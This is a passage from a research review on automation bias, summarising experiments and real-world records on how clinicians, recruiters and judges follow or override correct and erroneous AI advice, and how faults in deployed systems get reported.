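*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half of the physicians could consult the chatbot's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

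Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the flawed cases. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group did so.

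However, both groups had access to ChatGPT, and the first group had good advice on every case. A physician who noticed a planted error and relied on their own knowledge could still score lower than one given the right answer. The gap therefore includes both the harm of being misled and the loss of correct help. The trial measured accuracy, so its results do not show what the physicians believed about ChatGPT.

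The best-known earlier experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers were right 81.3% of the time after a correct suggestion and 24.8% after a wrong one, while the figures for the most experienced were 82.3% and 45.5%.

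The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, without using a real AI system. They made the first ten correct, to establish the supposed system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. A reader who initially treated every error rate as equally likely should have thought the system about 92% reliable after the first ten suggestions, but it was right only 70% of the time after that. Some of the readers' errors may therefore have come from sound reasoning on misleading evidence, like those of the radiologist in the earlier worked example. Sánchez notes that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how often this happens in a hospital.

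### Experience and the kind of error

Smaller studies have found that experience can offer more protection than it did in the mammography experiment. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial program that looks for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program's markings and once without. The program had wrongly marked something harmless in ten of the scans, so the study could directly compare the effects of wrong advice and no advice.

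The three least experienced readers were certain that a vessel the program falsely marked was healthy in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these findings with the program, up from 9 without it. The three most experienced readers were certain that the vessel was healthy in 19 of 30 readings either way. With only three people in each group, one unusually credulous or stubborn reader could have changed the result considerably.

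The program also helped readers find true aneurysms. The share detected rose from 88% to 97% across all readers, and from 69% to 100% among the least experienced. Novices who trusted the program caught aneurysms they would otherwise have missed, but they also became suspicious of more healthy vessels. A hospital might accept the needless scans that result, which usually aren't fatal, to avoid missing an aneurysm that could kill the patient.

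When a program misses a disease, the doctor has no AI finding to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, so this study too is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice. But it suggests that people treat the lack of an AI prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong.

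In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers wrongly given a lower risk, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Trainees in their fourth and fifth years, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3% overall.

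The trainees also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The juniors' median rating was 4 for sound estimates and 3 for wrong ones, while the seniors' fell from 5 to 1. The juniors were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates but often still chose the wrong next step. Suspecting an error may not be enough to correct it if a person doesn't know the right answer.

A radiography experiment found that people can lose trust in a poor system without being told that it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI that had done well in laboratory tests but correctly classified only 12 of the study's 21 X-ray examinations. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three examinations, first without the AI, then with heatmaps showing where it had focused, and finally with its diagnosis. The feedback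 improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and when students judged images that showed disease. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, yet their stated trust in the AI fell over the session. They must have based this on the images and the AI's feedback, although a strange heatmap could have lowered their trust as easily as a wrong diagnosis.

### Recruiters with and without advice

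Recruiters make similar mistakes. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Participants checked 16 invented CVs against a list of criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Half of the candidates met the criteria. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the results of an earlier screening, which was right for 12 of the 16 CVs.

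In the experiment with 242 human-resources employees, those without advice judged 68% of CVs correctly, compared with 71% for those given correct advice and 56% for those given wrong advice. Employees therefore agreed with wrong advice about 44% of the time. But those without advice misjudged about 32% of CVs, so nearly three-quarters of the mistakes made with wrong advice would probably have happened anyway. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice therefore exaggerates how often it misled them.

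The same care is needed when comparing studies, because many compare wrong advice only with right advice.

| Operators | Compared with | Correct in the comparison | Correct when the AI or advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Right advice | 80% | 20% |
| Most experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Right advice | 82% | 46% |
| Junior trainees, next step (Atman and colleagues) | Right advice | 77% | 45% |
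| Senior trainees, next step (Atman and colleagues) | Right advice | 91% | 89% |
| Human-resources employees (Cecil and colleagues) | Right advice | 71% | 56% |
| Human-resources employees (Cecil and colleagues) | No advice | 68% | 56% |
| Breast-screening readers, cancers the AI missed (described by Sánchez) | No AI | 71% | 39% |

The recruiters did not follow advice blindly either. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have judged 75% of the CVs correctly, but the employees who received advice averaged 67% to 68%, no better than those without it. Rejecting good advice caused more errors than rejecting bad advice prevented. Doctors would also have done better by routinely deferring to the machine. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on complex cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, while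 GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### The same wrong advice from a colleague

If operators follow a machine because they think it is impartial, the same advice should mislead them less when it comes from a person. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

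Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy among both radiologists and other physicians, and labelling the advice as AI-produced made no significant difference to accuracy. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Among the other physicians, 42% always did and 17% never did. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not protect them from its errors.

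Cecil and colleagues made the same comparison in hiring. They attributed the screening either to a program called AI-Hire or to Julia Schmid, a recruiter who had recently joined the company. The human-resources employees judged 68% of CVs correctly with the program's advice and 67% with Schmid's. The source had no significant effect on their accuracy, confidence or opinion of the advice. Students did slightly better with the human's advice, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as attitudes to AI.

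*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used the same materials as Gaube and colleagues, did find that physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice was labelled as an AI's. All the advice was correct, so giving more weight to the AI would have helped them. The experiment did not test whether the label would also have made them follow wrong advice more often.

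Sánchez suggests that over-reliance may reflect how doctors take advice under uncertainty, whoever gives it. The experiments with labels support this, but they do not rule out a role for perceived neutrality, because changing the label from "radiologist" to "AI" changes several beliefs about the adviser at once. If people think a machine is more impartial than an experienced colleague but less competent, the two beliefs could cancel out, and the label would have no visible effect.

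The tasks also gave participants little reason to think about impartiality. Few people suspect a colleague of favouring one diagnosis of a chest X-ray out of prejudice, so they gain little reassurance from an adviser they believe cannot be prejudiced. People have more reason to suspect prejudice in hiring, but Cecil and colleagues assigned the errors to CVs at random, without skewing them against women, older applicants or any other group. These experiments therefore test the effect of a machine label mainly on isolated errors.

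### False labels for groups of patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied an error repeated across a whole set of cases. They asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

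The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the group labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the other.

The doctors' own decisions made the false labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. A doctor who compared only the total recoveries would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well. To find the mistake, the doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. Records in a real clinic could be misleading in the same way if doctors withhold a drug from patients an AI predicts it won't help.

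In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Total recoveries would have been about equal in the two groups, so they no longer supported the labels. The doctors still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness for the two groups at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. They noticed neither that the labels were wrong nor that the drug didn't work.

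Vinas and colleagues expected the labels to have more influence on doctors who considered the AI reliable. In the first experiment, doctors rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. But those who gave higher ratings did not follow the labels significantly more closely when deciding whom to treat, and general attitudes to AI made no significant difference either. The doctors rated reliability after treating all 60 patients, so the ratings may partly reflect what they thought they had seen. The questions also covered only reliability and attitudes to AI, not whether doctors thought the AI was impartial.

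Describing the labels as an AI's work may not have mattered much here. In an earlier version of the experiment by the same group, members of the public made the same mistakes when they saw similar false labels that were not explicitly attributed to an AI. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that following the labels could be sensible when a disease is unfamiliar, since doctors are trained to rely on established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to.

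### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to varying how neutral participants thought the AI was. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants, based on their gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score.

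The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more, but neither group earned more for choosing fairly.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI, a "fair" AI or a "generic" AI. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality, while the generic AI used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told the fair-AI group that relying on the AI would ensure they did not discriminate, and warned the generic-AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed each group which characteristics its AI preferred.

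Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the other one. If professionals follow machines because they think them impartial, the fair AI should have had more influence. With either AI, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's grades clearly differed. Most would have earned more by always following its advice, and the researchers interpret the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

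Even this weak influence changed which groups the professionals favoured. Without AI, they favoured women over comparable men. The fair AI removed that bias, and the generic AI reversed it. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. A recruiter who usually ignored the AI could reasonably have felt independent of it, and the shift would have been visible only in the pooled decisions.

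This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that perceived neutrality makes operators defer, but it has limits. The professionals were paid for performance, so those with the generic AI may have followed it because they thought gender and nationality helped to predict results. Those with the fair AI may have doubted the researchers' assurance. The description also concerned the rule the AI applied, and a person can think a rule is discriminatory and still believe the machine has no prejudice. Because the warning told participants about the bias, the experiment could not test whether a belief in neutrality would have stopped them from discovering it.

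The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. Such a person may notice a skew, correctly attribute it to the system and still do nothing, even if they do not believe the machine is impartial.

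Recruiters who search for candidates themselves may do more to offset a program's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Lists from recruiters' manual searches were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates. Kaya analysed platform data and did not plant errors, so differences between the jobs or recruiters in the three groups could explain part of the result. Still, the extra search gave recruiters other candidates to compare with the AI's list, which participants choosing between two applicants did not have.

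Judges are harder to study this way because planting false risk scores in real bail hearings would be unethical. The trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues varied only whether judges saw a tool's recommendations, not whether they were right, so it cannot show how often a judge recognised a particular mistake. Records of judges' overrides are similarly limited because they lack outcomes for detained defendants.

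### Other reasons for following a machine

None of these experiments isolates the effect of perceived neutrality. Most of the opinions recorded were about the quality or reliability of the advice, or trust in its source. Cecil and colleagues, for example, combined ratings of how useful the advice was with ratings of how much participants trusted whoever gave it. Participants who accepted wrong advice rated it about as highly as correct advice they had accepted, which suggests that they thought it was accurate. If so, they had no need to consider whether its source was impartial.

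Lack of time may also make these errors more likely, but it doesn't seem to be necessary or sufficient for them. The human-resources employees had 45 seconds for each CV, but wrong advice also lowered accuracy when Cecil and colleagues gave 143 students unlimited time. Students without advice judged 73% of CVs correctly, while those with advice judged 62% correctly when the advice was wrong. The loss was about as large as in a similar experiment with a 60-second limit. In the aneurysm study, radiologists of every level worked faster with the program, but its false alarms did not significantly sway the most experienced.

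Some operators defer to a machine they think is wrong. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. A hospital that looked only at follow-up scans might conclude that its radiologists believed the program. Asking them to record their own opinion separately would show where they had doubts.

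The experiments give little reason to think that operators accept isolated errors because they believe the machine is neutral. Advice from a colleague misled them about as much, and other explanations have more direct support. The question is more open for skewed errors. A belief in impartiality should matter most when the skew is hidden, but the Joint Research Centre told its participants about the bias, and the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had no reason to think that the false labels reflected favouritism.

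### Training, explanations and warnings

Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were still misled after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped, if at all, although the trial is sometimes used as a discouraging example for training. The aneurysm and breast-imaging studies suggest that knowledge of the medical task protects people better, but researchers could not assign experience at random. Senior doctors may differ from junior ones in other ways, such as how comfortable they feel about disagreeing.

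Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly improve recruiters' accuracy when its advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues first tried heatmaps that coloured the words on a CV by their importance to the program. They then tried bar charts showing how far a candidate met each criterion. The charts should have made some errors obvious, such as when every bar showed that a criterion was met but the program still called the candidate unsuitable. Participants who saw the charts with wrong advice were more confident in their decisions on those CVs than people who had received no advice.

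According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested other remedies, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammography experiment did not test any of these. Accountability could backfire if radiologists expect more blame for overruling a program than for following it, as the two who worried about legal consequences did.

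Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In a 2026 follow-up to the trial of AI-trained physicians, with 72 participants, information about the AI's accuracy and case-by-case warnings improved performance. Doctors can use a general accuracy figure to judge how much to trust the system on average, and the warnings to decide which answers to check.

Suppose a program is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, and a warning appears on 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Doctors would see 205 warnings, 120 of them on real errors. They could find most of the program's mistakes by checking about a fifth of the cases, even if they still trusted the program in general and believed it was impartial.

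The other 30 errors would carry no warning, and doctors might examine those cases less carefully than before. The breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI did not mark them, and a missing warning might have the same effect. A warning system that checked each answer separately could also miss a skew across many answers.

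## Records of overrides, complaints and incident reports from systems in use

Courts, regulators and companies keep records of what people do when systems in everyday use affect real defendants, patients and applicants. Nobody knows how many errors these systems make, unlike in experiments where researchers plant the errors. The records also do not include anyone's opinion of whether the machine was neutral, so researchers can only infer that belief from behaviour, most of which has several possible causes.

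### How often judges overrule risk scores

Judges often overrule risk scores, which they would seldom do if they deferred to them as impartial. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending, and recommended that low scorers receive an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. The scores still had some influence, since offenders who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than similar offenders who just missed it. But judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

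The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments, or early court hearings, from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment estimates how likely a person is to return to court. In 88% of cases it recommended release on recognizance, or release on a promise to come back. Judges usually followed this advice for misdemeanours but usually did not for violent felonies.

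*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail decisions in a US city where judges saw both a score and a recommendation. The judges accepted most recommendations to release people but rejected more than half of those to detain them, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2024 summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

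| Study | What the tool advised | How often judges departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia | Alternative to jail or prison | More than 50% |
| Data Collaborative for Justice, violent felonies | Release on recognizance | 70% |
| Data Collaborative for Justice, nonviolent felonies | Release on recognizance | 49% |
| Data Collaborative for Justice, misdemeanours | Release on recognizance | 17% |
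| Angelova and colleagues, a US city | Release | 12% |
| Angelova and colleagues, a US city | Detention | 54% |
| Ben-Michael and Greiner, Wisconsin | Cash bail or release without it | Just over 30% |

Agreement with a score does not prove deference either, because the judge might have made the same decision without it. The Wisconsin trial can distinguish deference from independent agreement because Ben-Michael and Greiner randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and the judge would have agreed with most of the recommendations without seeing them.

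*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on AI. It notes that the best studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. These tools are mostly simple scoring formulas, and judges might respond differently to a program that wrote a persuasive argument for each recommendation.

A judge may override a risk score without thinking it is wrong or biased. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this leniency to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge in that tradition could regard the score as accurate and impartial and still overrule it because it measures risk, not blame.

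An override changes one decision but does not fix the tool. Unless somebody collects the overrides and asks for the reasons, the tool will give the same advice in the next similar case. A judge who overrules a mistaken score has noticed the error but may not have reported it to anyone.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

A change in Kentucky's bail law offers unusually good evidence about what leads judges to follow a machine's advice. Before June 2011, judges there saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but received no recommendation. The legislature then recommended against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the scoring method stayed the same.

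Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the new law to test two explanations for why judges followed the algorithm. If they followed it only because its predictions gave them information about the defendant, the law should have had no effect, since they already had the predictions. If they also worried about blame, the law should have made them more lenient, because they could point to the recommendation if someone they released committed a crime.

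Judges did become more lenient. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%, although the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website gives 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) puts the rate before the increase at 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Judges therefore still set money bail in roughly half or more of these cases after the legislature had advised against it.

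Perceived neutrality does not easily explain this increase, because the law did not change how impartial or biased the score was. Some judges may have taken the score more seriously once the legislature had endorsed it, but Albright's explanation is simpler and fits what judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac. Those judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

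A result from Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have the same cause. The tool allowed longer sentences for people with high scores and did not recommend shorter ones for anyone, yet average sentences fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political protection to be lenient, though they do not consider this proven.

### Who gains when judges depart from the score

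New York's assessment recommended release at nearly the same rate for Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies (78%, 78% and 77%). Judges followed those recommendations for 26% of the Black people, 32% of the Hispanic people and 43% of the white people. At these rates, about 203 of every 1,000 Black people facing such charges would get a recommended release, compared with about 331 of every 1,000 white people.

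The judges had information about these cases that the assessment lacked, so some of the gap may have been justified. But the Data Collaborative for Justice linked it to judges giving too much weight to factors such as earlier convictions, warrants and unstable housing. The assessment had already counted criminal history and living situation, so a judge who overruled it for those reasons was in effect counting them twice.

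The Intercept (2020) reports a similar problem in Kentucky, where a 2019 study found that judges were more likely to overrule a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. The score could also mislead, because it treated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. A manager at a bail charity said that homeless clients did return to court when the charity helped them.

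In her later study, Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. This disparity across the state could have arisen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike, so no defendant or judge could have discovered it from a single courtroom.

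Following the advice more closely seems to reduce racial gaps in some places. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed release recommendations more often. Those judges released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom followed the recommendations, with no difference in reoffending. In Virginia, however, racial gaps in sentencing grew in the courts that responded most to risk scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

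Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. About 90% of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher. These judges became less likely to release defendants after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. The 10% who beat the algorithm did not react this way, and said they paid more attention to relevant facts it did not consider, such as drug use.

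The Wisconsin tool, by contrast, was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. Following it automatically would have led to more cash bail for people who would not have reoffended, so overruling it often prevented an error. High override rates therefore show that judges are willing to disagree with a machine, but not that they can tell when it is wrong.

### What reports on medical devices can show

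No comparable record exists of how often doctors overrule AI across American hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does keep a public database, MAUDE, of problems with medical devices that have been reported to it. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and doctors can file reports voluntarily.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined this database when the FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices. They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to the 823 devices in their dataset. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor that works with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The researchers say that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but by the counts in their table,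 the four most-reported types of product accounted for only 82%. On either figure, most AI devices had few reports or none.

The reports also lacked basic details. None included the location of the event, and 73% did not include whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. About a third had no date. Investigators who don't know where or when a program failed will struggle to find out whether it fails more often in one hospital or for one group of patients.

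Even a complete report may contain little information about the AI. Some users of the glucose monitor had caused the problem themselves, in one case by using expired test strips. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and according to both, the device was not involved. Another patient received a wrongly reassuring heart analysis because a human analyst had made a mistake. A remote monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people had just two reports. Babic and colleagues point out that a product with many reports may simply have a conscientious manufacturer.

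A later count is larger but has the same weaknesses. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, cites at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may involve a broken cable or a battery, or an AI fault that the person reporting it did not recognise.

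Reuters' main example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In about three years on the market without AI, it drew reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection with any injury.

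Nobody can tell from the rise in reports how often the system errs, because the number of operations that used it in each period and the share of its errors that people report are both unknown. Suppose that surgeons use a device in 100,000 operations and file 100 reports. If they report half of its errors, it errs in 0.2% of operations, but if they report only 1%, it errs in 10%. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, make the same objection to device reports in general, and add that the reports rarely distinguish AI errors from problems with the hardware, the users or the way a hospital works.

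Sebin and Karaman Sebin also describe a study that avoided this problem by reviewing cases instead of waiting for reports. Reviewers examined 1,469 visits to primary-care clinics in Kenya where a language model advised the staff. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8%, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final medical notes. The staff therefore seem to have kept 48 of the 115, about 42%, out of the notes. A hospital that relied on incident reports could not have calculated either percentage. But harmful advice in the notes did not necessarily injure anyone, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

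### Recalls without earlier reports

Recalls show that somebody eventually acted on a fault. Reuters cites a 2025 research letter that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came less than a year after authorisation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. They searched for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

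Neither source had a matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The manufacturers may have discovered these faults through their own tests or customers' private complaints, in which case correction worked without public reports. The search may also have missed some reports filed under a different product name. Still, a regulator who waited for reports in these sources would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

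The most common type of problem recorded for the 43 recalled devices was with how people used them (12 devices), followed by the software's operation (11) and the output (10). A company can describe the same event as a product fault or a user mistake, and this affects whether anybody changes the product. At least 16 reports described Medtronic's AI heart monitors as failing to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents, and told Reuters that only one of the 16 was a genuine missed event and that none had harmed a patient.

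### Missed findings and skewed results

An AI that overlooks a disease is especially unlikely to appear in an incident report. Suppose a program detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays, the example used in *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026). Of 1,000 patients with a nodule, 50 receive a result of "no findings". A radiologist who sees that result may look less carefully and miss the nodule too. When another doctor finds the nodule a year later, the hospital records that the radiologist overlooked it. The report may not mention the program, because it gave no wrong instruction to quote.

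Karraz and Shahin offer this as a theory and have no new data on how often it happens. The British breast-screening experiment, in which readers overlooked more cancers when the AI failed to mark them, makes the theory plausible. The radiologist is partly responsible for such an error, but correcting the radiologist does not stop the program from missing the next patient's nodule.

The database is even less suited to systematic errors. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. None of the 70 healthy patients' cases can show on their own that the program was wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. The error appears only when someone compares the predictions with the results for the whole group. The same is true if a program is less accurate for women or older patients.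 A form about what happened to one patient has no place to record such a pattern, even if a doctor suspects one.

### Faults that doctors mention only to colleagues

Medical staff often fail to report problems with ordinary software too. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical record systems, which store notes and test results and handle prescriptions. The survey was not about AI. Of the 1,933 physicians who completed it, 398 said that an incident involving the system had put a patient's safety at risk in the previous four weeks.

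Of those 398 physicians, 41.0% had told colleagues, 34.7% had told a supervisor, 32.2% had used an incident reporting system, and 25.6% had told the IT department or the vendor. Half (49.7%) had used none of the formal channels. This includes the 17.6% who had told nobody, which leaves about 32% who had told only colleagues or supervisors. The physicians in this half had noticed a problem and linked it to the software, but the people who could change the software may never have heard about the problem.

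Fewer than one in ten of the 20,245 physicians invited took part in the survey, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The survey also recorded what physicians considered risky, without checking whether the software was at fault. It is still a useful comparison for AI, because doctors have little reason to think of a slow or confusing records system as impartial. If about half of such incidents go unreported through formal channels, a similar rate for AI could be explained without a belief that machines are neutral.

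Schwappach and colleagues note that staff may file a software fault under a different heading, for example by recording a wrong dose caused by a badly designed screen as a medication error. The researchers could not classify 24 of the events in their survey because the descriptions were too brief to show whether the software had contributed. They also report that some vendors' contracts contain "gag clauses" that restrict clinicians from sharing details of safety problems, such as screenshots.

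### What refused applicants learn

Applicants for loans and jobs have less information than doctors. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses someone credit must either give the main reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. The law does not generally require the lender to say whether a program made the decision. If a notice gives "length of employment" as the reason, a woman who has worked for the same firm for twelve years has enough information to suspect an isolated error, such as a wrong start date in the lender's records, and dispute it.

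The reason given on a lender's refusal notice is not enough to reveal a systematic error. If the program penalises short employment too heavily, and so refuses more women who have returned to work after caring for children, the reason on each notice will be true. An applicant who has been in her job for eight months has nothing to correct. To detect the error, she would need to know how the lender treated men with similar finances, which isn't on the notice.

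Job applicants often learn even less, since federal law does not generally require US employers to explain a rejection. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to tell candidates about the tools it covers. The city still reported no complaints, which could mean that candidates were satisfied, did not know about the notices or could not see anything wrong.

Public records do not provide a reliable complaint rate for automated decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes many complaints about lenders, but it sorts them by product and type of problem, not by whether software made the decision. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti therefore had to search customers' written accounts for words such as "algorithm", which would miss customers who did not know an algorithm was involved. Federal mortgage data list applications and refusals but not whether the applicant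 objected, so Dai and colleagues had to simulate complaints.

Repayment records leave out refused applicants, so an appeal is one of the few ways a lender could learn of a wrongful refusal. The share of appeals that succeed would still differ from the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

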